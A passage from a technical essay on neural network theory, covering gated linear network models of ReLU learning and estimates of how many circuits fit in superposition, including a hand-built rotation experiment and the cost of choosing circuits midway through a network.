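All gates contribute equally to the kernel in the infinitely wide network, but at finite width training can make some contribute more. With one hidden layer, the kernel then contains $g(x)^\top U g(x')$ in place of $g(x) \cdot g(x')$, where $U$ is an $M \times M$ matrix that depends on the training data. Li and Sompolinsky tested this on 100 inputs in five groups, with answers that depended mainly on one group. The entries of $U$ grew for gates that take input from this group, and narrower networks, in which the effect is stronger, generalised better. The calculation describes the distribution of weights at the end of a particular noisy form of training, not each step of ordinary gradient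 descent. The calculation also becomes unwieldy with depth, since 20 gates and three hidden layers require a matrix with 8,000 rows.

### How quickly each path learns

Kernels for infinitely wide networks with fixed gates leave out much of what changes inside a network during training. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen introduced gated deep linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) to calculate these changes. Their gates turn whole layers of neurons, or the connections between layers, on or off. For each training example, the experimenter specifies the gates along with the input and the correct answer.

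Each path $p$ then has its own effective dataset, made up of the examples for which it is open. As Jarvis and colleagues set out the method, two kinds of correlation matrix summarise these datasets:

$$\Sigma^{yx}(p) = \big\langle g_p\, y\, x^\top \big\rangle, \qquad \Sigma^{x}(j,p) = \big\langle g_j\, g_p\, x\, x^\top \big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all training examples, $y$ is the correct answer, and $g_p$ is 1 if path $p$ is open and 0 if not. The first matrix relates inputs to answers, and the second describes the inputs for which paths $j$ and $p$ are both open. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each. If the weights of every layer $e$ line up with these directions, their strengths $B_e$ follow

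$$\tau \frac{d}{dt} B_e = \sum_{p \ni e} B_{p \setminus e}\Big[S(p) - \sum_{j} B_j\, D(j,p)\Big].$$

Here, $S(p)$ and $D(j,p)$ contain the strengths from the two correlation matrices, $B_{p \setminus e}$ is the product of the other layers on the path, and $j$ runs over all paths with the same endpoint as $p$. The constant $\tau$ sets the time scale. The bracket is the part of the answer that the network has not yet learned.

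For one direction on a single path with two equally strong layers, the product of their strengths, $a$, follows

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a\,d),$$

where $s$ and $d$ are the entries of $S$ and $D$ for that direction. It grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at $s/d$. If $a$ starts at 0.001 and $d = 1$, it reaches half its final value after about $1.9\tau$ when $s = 2$ and $3.5\tau$ when $s = 1$. Paths with stronger correlations therefore learn first, and what they learn leaves less error for the others to correct.

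The method assumes that the correlation matrices have the same directions and that the weights align with them. Without the first assumption, a more complicated equation still holds. The second assumption is stricter, although Jarvis and colleagues argue it amounts to assuming the network successfully learns features.

### Comparisons with ReLU networks

Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiment with frozen gates was part of a wider comparison, in which they trained value networks with gates from different sources. They used a fully connected network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One of the convolutional networks had a pooling layer, which averages each channel over the whole image. These are the average test accuracies over five runs with the Adam training method:

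| Source of the gates | MNIST | CIFAR-10, no pooling | CIFAR-10, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature network, never trained | 96.0% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| Feature network trained with the value network | 98.2% | 69.5% | 77.1% |
| Trained ReLU network, then frozen | 97.8% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 98.1% | 72.4% | 80.3% |

In the last column, random gates scored 13 percentage points lower than the ReLU network, while gates taken from a trained ReLU network scored only 0.6 points lower. On MNIST, random gates did nearly as well, so an easy task can hide the importance of learning the gates.

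Fiat and colleagues likewise found that GaLU networks with random gates did only slightly worse than ReLU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. When the networks were too small to memorise all their training examples, a GaLU network needed about twice as many units to match a ReLU network. Both kinds of network performed at chance when determining whether the number of −1s among 100 inputs was even.

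Banerjee and colleagues compared their network, which learns its half-space gates, with ReLU networks and with the random gates of Veness and colleagues. On data labelled by decision trees with 20 inputs, the learned gates reached 96.1% accuracy, the ReLU networks 90.6% and the random gates 66.8%. With 500 inputs, all three did poorly, at 65.1%, 62.1% and 59.6% respectively. These trees are made of half-space tests, which favours gates of the same form, so the results on 20 real tabular datasets are more informative. The learned gates beat the ReLU network on 18 of them and tied on one, although half of the 18 leads were smaller than one percentage point. On such data, gates that each need one dot product can evidently replace gates that depend on earlier activations. The experiments did not cover language or images.

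The number of gates, $M$, also affects accuracy. Li and Sompolinsky trained globally gated networks with 1,000 hidden units to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits. They compared random half-space gates with gates pretrained by grouping the unlabelled images into $M$ clusters, where each gate's value was the probability that an image belonged to its cluster. As $M$ grew, both versions approached the error rate of a ReLU network of the same width, but the clustered gates needed a smaller $M$ to do so. Fewer gates can therefore suffice if they reflect the structure of the data, even if they are not trained on the task.

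Opening fewer gates can help a network keep tasks apart, but only up to a point. In another experiment, Li and Sompolinsky trained the network to classify digits whose pixels were shuffled in ten different ways. As they raised the threshold for opening a gate, the sets of gates open for different shuffles overlapped less. The error rate fell at first, but then rose because the network with very few open gates was too close to linear for the task.

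### When gates and weights change together

Many of these calculations assume that gates and weights are independent, which is not true in ReLU networks. If a ReLU neuron has only positive inputs and its gate is open, its incoming weights cannot all be negative. Training connects the two further, since changing the weights can also flip gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge that ReLU gates do not satisfy their independence assumption. Fiat and colleagues say that using the same vector for a neuron's gate and its weights steers training in a better direction on some problems.

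The first connection seems to matter little. When Lakshminarayanan and Singh gave the frozen feature network the same starting weights as the value network, which reproduces the dependence in an untrained ReLU network, accuracy was again 67.1% (last column of the table). Preventing the gates from learning causes the larger drop in accuracy.

In very wide networks the weights barely move during training, so few gates change, which is one argument for fixing them. Fiat and colleagues prove that the best GaLU network with random gates is competitive with the best ReLU network whose weights stay close to their starting values. The proof doesn't cover the networks in which learning the gates produced the 13-point gain.

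Jarvis and colleagues address networks that do learn features. They define a rectified linear network as a gated deep linear network whose output equals that of a given ReLU network on every training example throughout training. Once they have suitable gates, they can use the equations for gated linear networks to calculate how the ReLU network learns.

Their first task has four examples. The first two coordinates form an XOR pattern, where the class depends on whether their signs match, so no linear boundary can separate the classes using these alone. The third coordinate is $+\Delta$ for one class and $-\Delta$ for the other, so it separates them linearly whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. Jarvis and colleagues compared a gated network with one path per class to another with one path per example. The loss curve of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely matched that of whichever gated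 network learned faster.

The singular values explain when the faster network changes. If the first two coordinates are always 1 or −1, they cancel when averaged over a class, so each class path has a singular value of $\Delta/2$. Each example path has a singular value of $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. With small starting weights, learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value, so the two networks are equally fast when

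$$\frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}{4}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82.$$

Jarvis and colleagues report this crossover. Below it, the ReLU network learns a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would work.

In a second task, the network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to produce the object's properties, some of which depended on the context. The matching gated network had four modules, and each context-specific module was active in two contexts rather than one. Each of these modules also produced errors that the others had to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this set of gates is the only one that reproduces the ReLU network on the task.

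This reply shows that fixed gates can describe a ReLU network that learns features, but only in limited settings. Both tasks are small and synthetic, and in both the gates stay constant from the start of training, so the gated networks do not have to reproduce gates that change with the weights. The match also covers only the training examples. The gates are listed separately for each example, with no rule for computing them for a new input. For the XOR task, Jarvis and colleagues chose the candidate gates by intuition. Their more general method clusters the gates of a ReLU network, so it requires running that network first.

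Even a perfect account of training would not explain what happens when a trained network runs. In a ReLU network, changing a hidden activation can affect other gates only if there is more than one hidden layer. With a single hidden layer, every gate is already a half-space test on the input.

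## How many circuits fit when the active ones are known from the start

Fixing the gates let Li and Sompolinsky calculate how many random examples a network can memorise. A similar assumption lets us estimate how many circuits, meaning separate small computations, fit into one set of weights. The circuits share neurons, and each input determines which few circuits run.

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extended this estimate from the logic gates that Hänni and colleagues had used to circuits made of any small neural network. Its main conclusion was that the number of circuits grows with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons. But its error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, because, as Linda Linsefors found, the noise in that design grows too fast from one layer to the next. According to a 2025 note on the essay, the calculation was mistaken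 but the main conclusion still holds. The corrected version appeared in June 2025 and an experimental test of it in December, according to *Comp-In-Sup*, a LessWrong index of work on the subject.

### The set-up and its stated assumptions

Suppose there are $T$ circuits, each a small MLP with $d$ neurons in every layer. Circuit $t$ computes

$$a_t^l = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_t^l\, a_t^{l-1}),$$

where $l$ is the layer, $w_t^l$ is the circuit's weight matrix and $a_t^l$ is the list of its $d$ activations. The large network has $D$ neurons per layer. If every circuit had its own neurons, only $D/d$ circuits would fit. The aim is to fit more than that, on condition that at most $z$ circuits are active on any input.

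The corrected version lists four assumptions:

- The number of active circuits, $z$, is much smaller than $D/d$.
- An inactive circuit is robust to noise, so a small error in its activations at one layer does not change its activations at the next.
- All the neurons of an inactive circuit have the value 0.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

A ReLU can provide the robustness that the second assumption requires. If a neuron in an inactive circuit has a pre-activation of −1, an error of 0.3 raises it to −0.7, and the output is still 0.

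The list of assumptions changed when the experimenters built a real network. Their circuits shared some of their weights, which broke the fourth assumption, so they changed the embedding to allow sharing. The new embedding requires all circuits to have the same bias terms in a given layer. They also added the condition that an active circuit must not amplify errors relative to its signal, which the earlier version had required but not stated.

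### Embedding and read-off

The construction first divides the $D$ neurons of each layer into $d$ groups. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4$, there are four groups of 250. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on. Each circuit neuron has $S$ copies on different network neurons in its group. The experiment used $T = 557$ circuits and $S = 6$ copies, so 3,342 copies shared the 250 neurons of each group, and each network neuron served about 13 circuits.

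Two circuits may share at most one neuron in a group. The allocation method ensures this by placing each circuit's copies at regular, carefully chosen intervals. For example, a circuit with copies on neurons 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 shares only neuron 0 with a circuit on neurons 0, 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55. With 250 neurons and six copies per circuit, the method fits 557 circuits. No method could fit more than 2,075, because each circuit uses up 15 of the 31,125 possible pairs of neurons.

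To read off a circuit neuron's value, one averages its copies. Let $E_t^l$ be the matrix that writes circuit $t$'s values onto its network neurons, and let $U_t^l = \frac{1}{S}(E_t^l)^\top$ be the matrix that averages them again. From the second layer on, the weights of the large network are

$$W^l = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t^l\, w_t^l\, U_t^{l-1}.$$

Each term takes one circuit's previous activations, applies the circuit's weights and writes the results to the circuit's neurons. The sum covers all $T$ circuits on every input, because a network's weights do not change with the input. The allocation is reshuffled at each layer, so circuits that overlap in one layer usually do not overlap in the next.

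The first layer is easier because the network does not have to read each circuit's starting values from shared neurons. Those values enter the network in the right places, with the first weight matrix already applied.

### How errors build up

Errors first appear when an active circuit shares neurons with an inactive one. Take one neuron of an inactive circuit, with its $S$ copies. Each copy coincides with a copy from a given active circuit with probability $S/(D/d) = Sd/D$, so the chance that the two circuits share a neuron is about $S^2d/D$, or 14% in the example. When they do, the average picks up $1/S$ of the active circuit's value. For a signal of size 1, the mean squared error is therefore

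$$\frac{S^2 d}{D} \times \frac{1}{S^2} = \frac{d}{D}.$$

With $z$ active circuits whose signals are uncorrelated, the mean squares add, and the typical overlap error on an inactive circuit is $\sqrt{zd/D}$. In the example this is 0.063 for $z = 1$. The number of copies does not affect the typical error, but it limits the worst error, which is about $z/S$. An active circuit gets the same kind of error from the other $z-1$ active circuits, so a single active circuit has no overlap error at layer 1.

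At layer 2, these errors return to the active circuits. An inactive circuit's activations should be zero, but the network now reads small nonzero values. Its weights are still part of $W^l$, so the layer multiplies the errors by those weights and sends the results to the circuit's neurons. If all these neurons passed the errors on, the noise would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. With 557 circuits the factor is 1.49, which compounds to 7.4 over five layers.

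The ReLUs prevent most of this growth. Where a neuron belongs only to inactive circuits, its pre-activation is below zero, and a small error leaves it there. An active circuit's neurons have open gates, however, and noise passes through them along with the signal. Each of the roughly $T$ inactive circuits has a mean squared error of $zd/D$, and a fraction $d/D$ of it reaches a given active circuit through shared neurons. The total is

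$$T \times \frac{d}{D} \times \frac{zd}{D} = \frac{zTd^2}{D^2}.$$

Every later layer adds about the same amount again. Reshuffling keeps the contributions uncorrelated, so the typical error on an active circuit from layer 2 onward is of order

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}.$$

The error on inactive circuits stays near $\sqrt{zd/D}$ because the ReLUs remove it at each layer. With $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 4$, $T = 557$, $z = 1$ and a signal of size 1, the formula gives an error scale of 0.09 at layer 2 and 0.21 at layer 6. These figures leave out constant factors that depend on the circuits.

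Toy models with a single computing layer can make computation in superposition look easier than it is in deep networks, because there are no later computing layers for errors to affect.

### The bound on the number of circuits

For the typical error to stay small, $T$ must be well below $D^2/(zd^2)$. The condition is stricter if every circuit has to work on every input. The largest of $n$ random errors from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical one. There are many ways to choose $z$ active circuits out of $T$, and the logarithm of their number is roughly $z \ln T$. The squared worst-case error is therefore larger than the typical one by a factor of order $z \log T$, which brings in a second factor of $z$:

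$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. In the example with $z = 1$, there are 557 possible choices of active circuit, so the largest error should be about 3.6 times the typical one, or 0.34 at layer 2.

Doubling the network's width allows four times as many circuits, while doubling the number active at once cuts how many fit to a quarter. With $z = 1$, the bound requires that, in each layer, the circuits' $Td^2$ weights be no more than the network's $D^2$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. *Circuits in Superposition* gives a reason to expect such a limit from any design. Specifying each circuit takes some minimum number of bits, and the network can store those bits only in its own parameters.

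The number of features that a layer can store is far larger. *Some costs of superposition*, an earlier essay by Linsefors, estimates that $n$ neurons can represent up to about $e^{n/8}$ features if few are present at once. When each circuit needs $d$ values and the network only has to store them, the corresponding limit is

$$T_{\text{storage}} \approx \frac{1}{d}\, e^{D/(8zd)}.$$

For $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 4$ and $z = 1$, this is about 9 trillion, compared with $D^2/d^2 = 62{,}500$ for circuits that compute. The figure in the exponent is rough, since the essay treats a worst-case bound on interference as the typical amount. But the exponential growth itself is well supported. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that when at most $k$ features are present, a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store $m$ features and read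 each one with a dot product.

The two limits differ because an absent feature adds nothing to the hidden state, whereas an inactive circuit's weights remain in the weight matrix. Storage noise therefore comes from the few features that are present, while computation noise comes from nearly all $T$ circuits, which is why $T$ appears in the error formula. Adler and Shavit prove a similar, nearly quadratic upper limit for certain families of logical tasks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this limit with the exponential one for storage.

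The bound counts independent circuits, and a language model may not need a separate one for each fact. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" both end in "Paris", so both lookups could use one set of neurons that outputs that word. The paper reporting the 2025 test speculates that models may memorise so much partly by sharing neurons in this way.

### The rotation experiment

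The experimenters tested the calculation by writing the weights of a 1,000-neuron MLP by hand. Each of the 557 circuits had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own randomly chosen angle, again and again, but only if its on-indicator was 1. Plain rotations would not have worked, because a rotation passes on a small error at full size. The conditional rotation is

$$x^l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(R_t\, x^{l-1} + 2\alpha^{l-1} - 1\big) - \alpha^{l-1},$$

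where $R_t$ is the rotation matrix, $\alpha$ is the on-indicator, and the formula adds and subtracts the same numbers in both coordinates. Suppose the rotation turns (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6). With $\alpha = 1$, the ReLU receives (0.2, 1.6) and leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 1 gives (−0.8, 0.6). With $\alpha = 0$ and a starting vector of zero, the ReLU receives −1 in both coordinates and returns 0, even if there is some noise.

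Two of each circuit's four neurons carry the vector. The other two recompute the on-indicator with the step function given earlier, which removes errors of up to 0.25 and lets larger ones through to the next layer. This part is identical in all 557 circuits, so its interference could add up in one direction. To prevent this, the experimenters embedded the circuits' average weights separately, with small negative entries that make the interference average out to zero.

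Each circuit had six layers, counting the input, and so performed five rotations. The experimenters measured error as the distance between the correct vector and the one they read off. The correct vector has length 1, so always answering zero gives an error of 1, which served as the baseline. They ran every circuit once on its own, then ran 55,700 random pairs and 55,700 random triples.

| Active circuits | Rotations on which the average error beat the baseline | Rotations on which every circuit beat it |
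|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four | First two |
| 2 | First three | First only |
| 3 | First three | None |

The predictions were good while errors were small, but they increasingly underestimated the errors in later layers. For one active circuit, the simple formula gives an error scale of 0.19 at layer 5, where the average circuit did no better than the baseline. The calculation assumes that noise never opens the gate of a neuron that belongs only to inactive circuits. Once errors are large enough to open some of these gates, more noise gets through and opens others. The experimenters call this runaway activation a seizure, and think it starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits and spreads from there.

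The 0.25 threshold helps explain why a second active circuit did so much damage. When one active circuit shares neurons with an inactive circuit, it raises the inactive circuit's on-indicator by 1/6, or about 0.17, which the step function removes. If two active circuits overlap it in different places, the indicator rises to 0.33, and the step function no longer removes the error. By the overlap probabilities above, around ten of the 555 inactive circuits would share neurons with both active circuits. Constants also matter. A more detailed formula for these particular circuits gives an error at layer 2 of 0.09 with one active circuit and 0.38 with two, because the weights common to all circuits carry more interference than the rotations do.

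Linsefors reports that the method works when $Td^2/D^2$ is below about 0.004. At $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4$, that allows 250 circuits, as many as would fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold held at a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing. The test supports the error calculation where its assumptions hold. However, 557 circuits are under 1% of the 62,500 the formula gives, and even with so few, problems appeared after a few layers. Extra layers that remove errors might help, but they could clean up only the on-indicators, because the rotating vectors do not take values from a fixed set.

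Few neurons fire in this construction. A single active circuit uses only 24 of the 1,000, whereas GPT-2's MLP neurons fire about 20% of the time. This difference doesn't rule out computation in superposition, because pairs of neurons can suppress noise while both are on. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals 1 for every $x$ above 1, so small changes in $x$ have no effect there.

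Hand-written weights cannot show whether training would find such a solution. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a small network trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, using 50 neurons. About two inputs were nonzero at a time. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each input over five to seven neurons, similar to the six copies in the hand-coded network, and used each neuron for 10 to 12 inputs. But the trained network has only one computing layer, so errors never return from inactive circuits and no circuits are chosen later.

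### The unlisted assumption

In discussing the experiment, Linsefors pointed out that the whole framework makes an assumption not on the list, which is that the circuits active for the rest of the run are known from the start. Linsefors described this assumption as convenient rather than realistic, and expects that in a real network the circuits used in later layers will depend on what earlier layers compute.

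The active circuits are chosen when the input is prepared, before the network runs. Each active circuit receives a starting vector and an on-indicator of 1, and every other circuit receives zeros.

The equation for a circuit is designed to keep the set of active circuits fixed across layers. Circuit $t$'s activations at layer $l$ depend only on its own activations at layer $l-1$, so other circuits can affect it only through interference, which the step function is meant to remove. The error calculation also assumes that the set is fixed. It divides the circuits into active and inactive once, then uses that division to determine both where noise arises at one layer and which gates let it through at the next.

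Among the five grades of dependence, this case is an early choice that then stays fixed, made before the first layer.

The Eiffel Tower question does not fit this scheme, because the capital-of-France circuit should start only after the landmark circuit has written France. If its indicator starts at 0, the capital-of-France circuit stays off. The network would need weights that carry the landmark circuit's output into that indicator to switch it on, and the error calculation has no term for such weights.

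In 2024, *Circuits in Superposition* claimed that nothing prevented small networks from running in series, with later ones taking the outputs of earlier ones as inputs. The corrected version warns that the bound might not apply directly to circuits that interact.

If the active circuits are fixed, the network could protect the on-indicators more simply by storing the list of active circuits once, in superposition, and copying it from layer to layer without recomputing it. Linsefors agreed that this would prevent seizures in the indicators, although the rotating vectors would still accumulate noise. The experimenters recomputed the indicators anyway because they wanted a method for circuits in general. They describe the step function as a stand-in for more complicated logic that would determine, from layer to layer, which circuits are on.

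A reader noted that the copied list would still be useful if some circuits switched off partway, because it would continue to rule out the $T - z$ circuits that never run. The list fails when a circuit that is not on it has to start. In the Eiffel Tower example, it would contain a 0 for the capital-of-France circuit at the layer where that circuit has to run. Listing every country's capital circuit as possibly active would avoid this, but it would also raise $z$, and the bound falls with the square of $z$.

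It is debatable how much a real transformer could determine early about which circuits will run. Linsefors observed that the model starts with only a token and its position, and that one attention layer adds only a little more information. The reader replied that some attention heads average over many tokens, so GPT-2 Small has a rough summary of the preceding text after its first attention layer. Such a summary might rule out many circuits without identifying exactly which ones will run.

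### One active circuit and no error

If exactly one circuit is active and the input names it, the noise can disappear altogether. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) divides the network's $D$ neurons into $D/d$ blocks of $d$ neurons. Each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks $(i, j)$, so there are

$$T = \left(\frac{D}{d}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{d^2}$$

circuits. The input contains the circuit's starting vector along with codes for $i$ and $j$.

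The network first loads the vector into block $i$. In the next layer, the code for $j$ adds a large negative number to the pre-activations of every block except $j$, so the ReLUs set those blocks to exactly zero. The weights that connect block $i$ to block $j$ are the first weight matrix of circuit $(i, j)$, and the code for $i$ supplies the circuit's bias terms. Block $j$ therefore contains the output of the circuit's first layer. The network then sends this output back to block $i$ through the circuit's second weight matrix, and continues alternating between the two blocks until the circuit is finished.

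Only one block holds nonzero values at a time, so no errors arise. The weights between one pair of blocks, in one direction, belong to a single circuit, so the design uses the whole $D \times D$ matrix without overlap. An $L$-layer circuit takes $L + 2$ layers because loading and unloading each need one. The codes require $D/d + \lceil \log_2(D/d) \rceil$ extra neurons. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4$, a network 1,258 neurons wide holds 62,500 circuits.

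Gibson tested a slightly wider version with 16,384 random one-layer circuits of width 8 and $D = 1{,}024$. Because the output has the same format as the input, more layers can be added in the same way. The number of circuits is also close to the limit given by a parameter count. For a wide network and circuits with 30 layers of eight neurons, that limit is only about 1.2 times the number of circuits.

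The design fails if two circuits are active at once. If circuits $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$ ran together, blocks 2 and 4 would both have to be open. Block 1 would then also send values to block 4, through weights that belong to circuit $(1, 4)$. Gibson therefore presents the construction as a solution for $z = 1$ that does not extend directly to larger $z$.

Commenters on *Ping pong computation in superposition* objected that if a designer may choose how the input encodes each circuit, the encoding could contain the circuit's weights. The network would then need only a general-purpose emulator to run the circuit from those weights, and the number of circuits would no longer depend on the network's size. This capacity would be illusory, because a real network has to store the weights somewhere. The corrected 2025 construction also puts a little of this information in the input, since its inputs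 arrive with the first weight matrix already applied.

One proposed remedy is to require the input to consist of the circuit's starting vector followed by a code just long enough to identify the circuit. Identifying one of 16,384 circuits takes 14 bits, while the 64 weights in one layer of a width-8 circuit take 512 bits at eight bits each. Another remedy is to consider only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width, so that the input has no room for all their weights, though the commenter who suggested this called it a hacky fix. Both remedies would keep the weights out of the input, but the input would still have to identify the circuit.

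## How capacity estimates change when circuits are chosen midway

The bound of roughly $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ circuits is for a network $D$ neurons wide in which the same $z$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, stay active from the first layer to the last. It assumes that the input identifies every circuit the network will need, which the question about the Eiffel Tower's country does not do. If the network can choose circuits midway, one part of the argument for the bound still holds, two parts become harder to satisfy, and there is a saving that the bound leaves out.

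Several of the estimates below extend the published formulas by simple arithmetic. Unless they name a source, they are illustrations, not published theorems.

### The limit on stored bits

A network whose weights take up 10 bits can perform at most 1,024 different tasks, because its weights have only 1,024 possible settings. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, apply this reasoning to any system that combines parameters with an input to produce an output. If the system can perform every task in a family $\mathcal{F}$ without error, then for almost every task the parameters must take up at least

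$$\log_2 |\mathcal{F}| \text{ bits.}$$

This part of the capacity argument holds under any routing because the proof places no restriction on how the system computes. The proof applies to networks that have a fixed route, use expert routers or decide everything at the last layer.

There are 1,000! ways to rearrange 1,000 features, so a network that can learn any of them needs about 8,500 bits. Computing 1,000 arbitrary ANDs, each of two features out of 1,000, takes about 18,900 bits. Adler and Shavit prove that the bits needed for $m'$ pairwise ANDs grow at least in proportion to $m' \log m'$, even if the network gets a fixed fraction of inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below one half. With square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ of these ANDs. The bound is weaker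 when the task doesn't specify the order of the outputs.

### Storing the links

If circuits can start other circuits, the weights have to record which ones. Suppose that each of the 557 circuits in the rotation experiment could hand over to any of four others. Listing the successors would take

$$557 \times 4 \times \log_2 556 \approx 20{,}000 \text{ bits.}$$

This is small compared with the 8 million bits needed to store one layer's million weights at eight bits each. If the successors differed at each of five handovers, the lists would still take only about 100,000 bits.

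Passing on a result can cost much more than naming its destination. If every link needs its own $d \times d$ matrix to translate one circuit's output into the next circuit's input, the 2,228 links use 35,648 weights per layer, while the circuits themselves use 8,912. With $k$ links per circuit and one active circuit, the parameter limit becomes

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{(1+k)\,d^2}.$$

For $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 4$ and $k = 4$, this is 12,500 circuits instead of 62,500.

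A shared format avoids most of this overhead. If every landmark circuit writes its country in the feature direction that the country circuits read, no pair of circuits needs its own translation. For example, the capital-of-France circuit only has to detect the France feature, whichever circuit wrote it.

### Starting a circuit from a noisy result

When the route is fixed, each on-indicator starts with the correct value and the network only has to preserve it, but if the route is chosen midway, the network has to compute some on-indicators from results that already contain errors.

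For the capital-of-France circuit, let $x_1$ be the read-off for "the question asks for a capital" and $x_2$ the read-off for France. The circuit should start only if both are 1. A step function can combine the two:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(x_1+x_2) - 2.5\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(x_1+x_2) - 3.5\big).$$

If the sum is 2, $a$ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and if the sum is 1, $a$ is 0. At the midpoint, 1.5, $a$ is 0.5. Later step functions round an indicator above 0.5 up to 1 and one below 0.5 down to 0, so the circuit fails to start if the two errors add up to less than −0.5.

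For 557 circuits with two active, the error formula gives each read-off an error scale of 0.13 at layer 2 and 0.30 at layer 6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.19 at layer 2 and 0.42 at layer 6. The chance that the circuit fails to start is then about 0.4% at layer 2 and 12% at layer 6. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors, but they show why late choices are more likely to fail than early ones.

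Another risk is that the wrong circuit starts. Every other capital circuit receives the same "capital" signal, so its sum is 1 and an error of 0.5 is enough to reach the midpoint. A circuit that receives neither signal would need an error of 1.5.

Small failure rates add up along a route. If a network makes 48 choices in a row and each fails independently with probability 1%, all 48 succeed with probability $0.99^{48}$, or 62%. Raising this to 95% would require cutting the failure rate to about 0.1% per choice. But a failed choice doesn't necessarily ruin the answer, because the hidden state still contains the earlier results and a later layer may be able to retry the choice.

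One response is to use more neurons for the indicators. A reader of *Rotations in Superposition*, the write-up of the rotation experiment, suggested this, and Linsefors agreed that shifting storage from the rotating vectors to the indicators might be better. But doubling the indicator neurons in each rotation circuit from two to four raises $d$ from 4 to 6, which lowers $D^2/d^2$ from 62,500 to about 27,800.

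### More combinations to protect

The bound for a network that must never fail depends on how many combinations of active circuits can occur. With a fixed route there are $\binom{T}{z}$ ways to choose $z$ circuits out of $T$. If the network can choose a new set at each of $L$ layers, there are up to

$$\binom{T}{z}^{L}$$

routes. The largest error grows with the square root of the logarithm of this number, and the exponent $L$ multiplies that logarithm by $L$. The worst squared error is therefore up to $L$ times as large, and the bound on the number of circuits falls to about $D^2/(L z^2 d^2)$.

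With 557 circuits, three active at a time and six layers, the natural logarithm of the number of possible routes rises from 17 to 103 when the active circuits can change at each layer. The largest error should then be about 14 times the typical one, compared with 6 times for a fixed route.

This estimate is pessimistic because it allows any set of circuits to follow any other. If only four circuits can follow each circuit, the number of routes is at most $\binom{T}{z}\,4^{z(L-1)}$, whose logarithm is 38. The squared error then grows by a factor of 2.2 instead of 6. Restricting the links reduces both storage and the number of cases that could go wrong.

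### Reusing circuits

In return, chaining greatly reduces the number of lookups a network has to store. Suppose a network knows 10,000 landmarks in 200 countries and 20 facts about each country, such as its capital and currency. To answer all 20 questions about each landmark's country, it can store 10,000 lookups from landmark to country and 200 × 20 = 4,000 from country to fact, for a total of 14,000. Without chaining, it would need 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 lookups from landmark to fact.

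Chaining also keeps $z$ small. A network with $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4$ has room for only 250 circuits side by side, so superposition would have no benefit if all 200 capital circuits were listed as active. A network that chooses midway activates only the capital circuit for France.

The saving is smaller if a lookup has to work at several depths. Answering "Who was the mother of Ada Lovelace's father?" takes a father lookup followed by a mother lookup, while "Who was the father of Ada Lovelace's mother?" takes them in the opposite order. Most networks have different weights in each layer, so they need a copy of each lookup in both early and late layers. Ten circuits that can run in any order over five steps therefore require 50 copies, but these allow $10^5$ = 100,000 different sequences.

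These sequences don't exceed the limit on stored bits, because they are not independent tasks. A description of the 50 copies is enough to work out all 100,000 sequences. A capacity estimate therefore has to specify whether it counts stored circuits or the sequences the network can build from them.

### Deep logic with error correction

Some theoretical models already let later computations depend on earlier ones. Hänni and colleagues study Boolean circuits, in which every value is 0 or 1 and each gate combines at most two values from the layer before. The Eiffel Tower question fits this form because one gate can output France and a later gate can use it as an input.

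The model requires only that at most $s$ values are 1 at each layer, and which ones they are need not be known in advance. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a fixed list of active circuits, but it excludes computations in which many values are 1 even at a single layer.

The main difficulty is noise. Hänni and colleagues require that each value can be read from the hidden state with a dot product, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every input. A layer that computes ANDs increases this error, which could grow exponentially over many such layers. They therefore place an error-correction layer between every two logical layers, which returns the same zeros and ones with a smaller error.

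A network built this way needs two layers for each layer of the Boolean circuit. If the circuit has $m$ values per layer, the required width is about

$$D \approx m^{2/3} s^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \approx \frac{D^{1.5}}{s^3},$$

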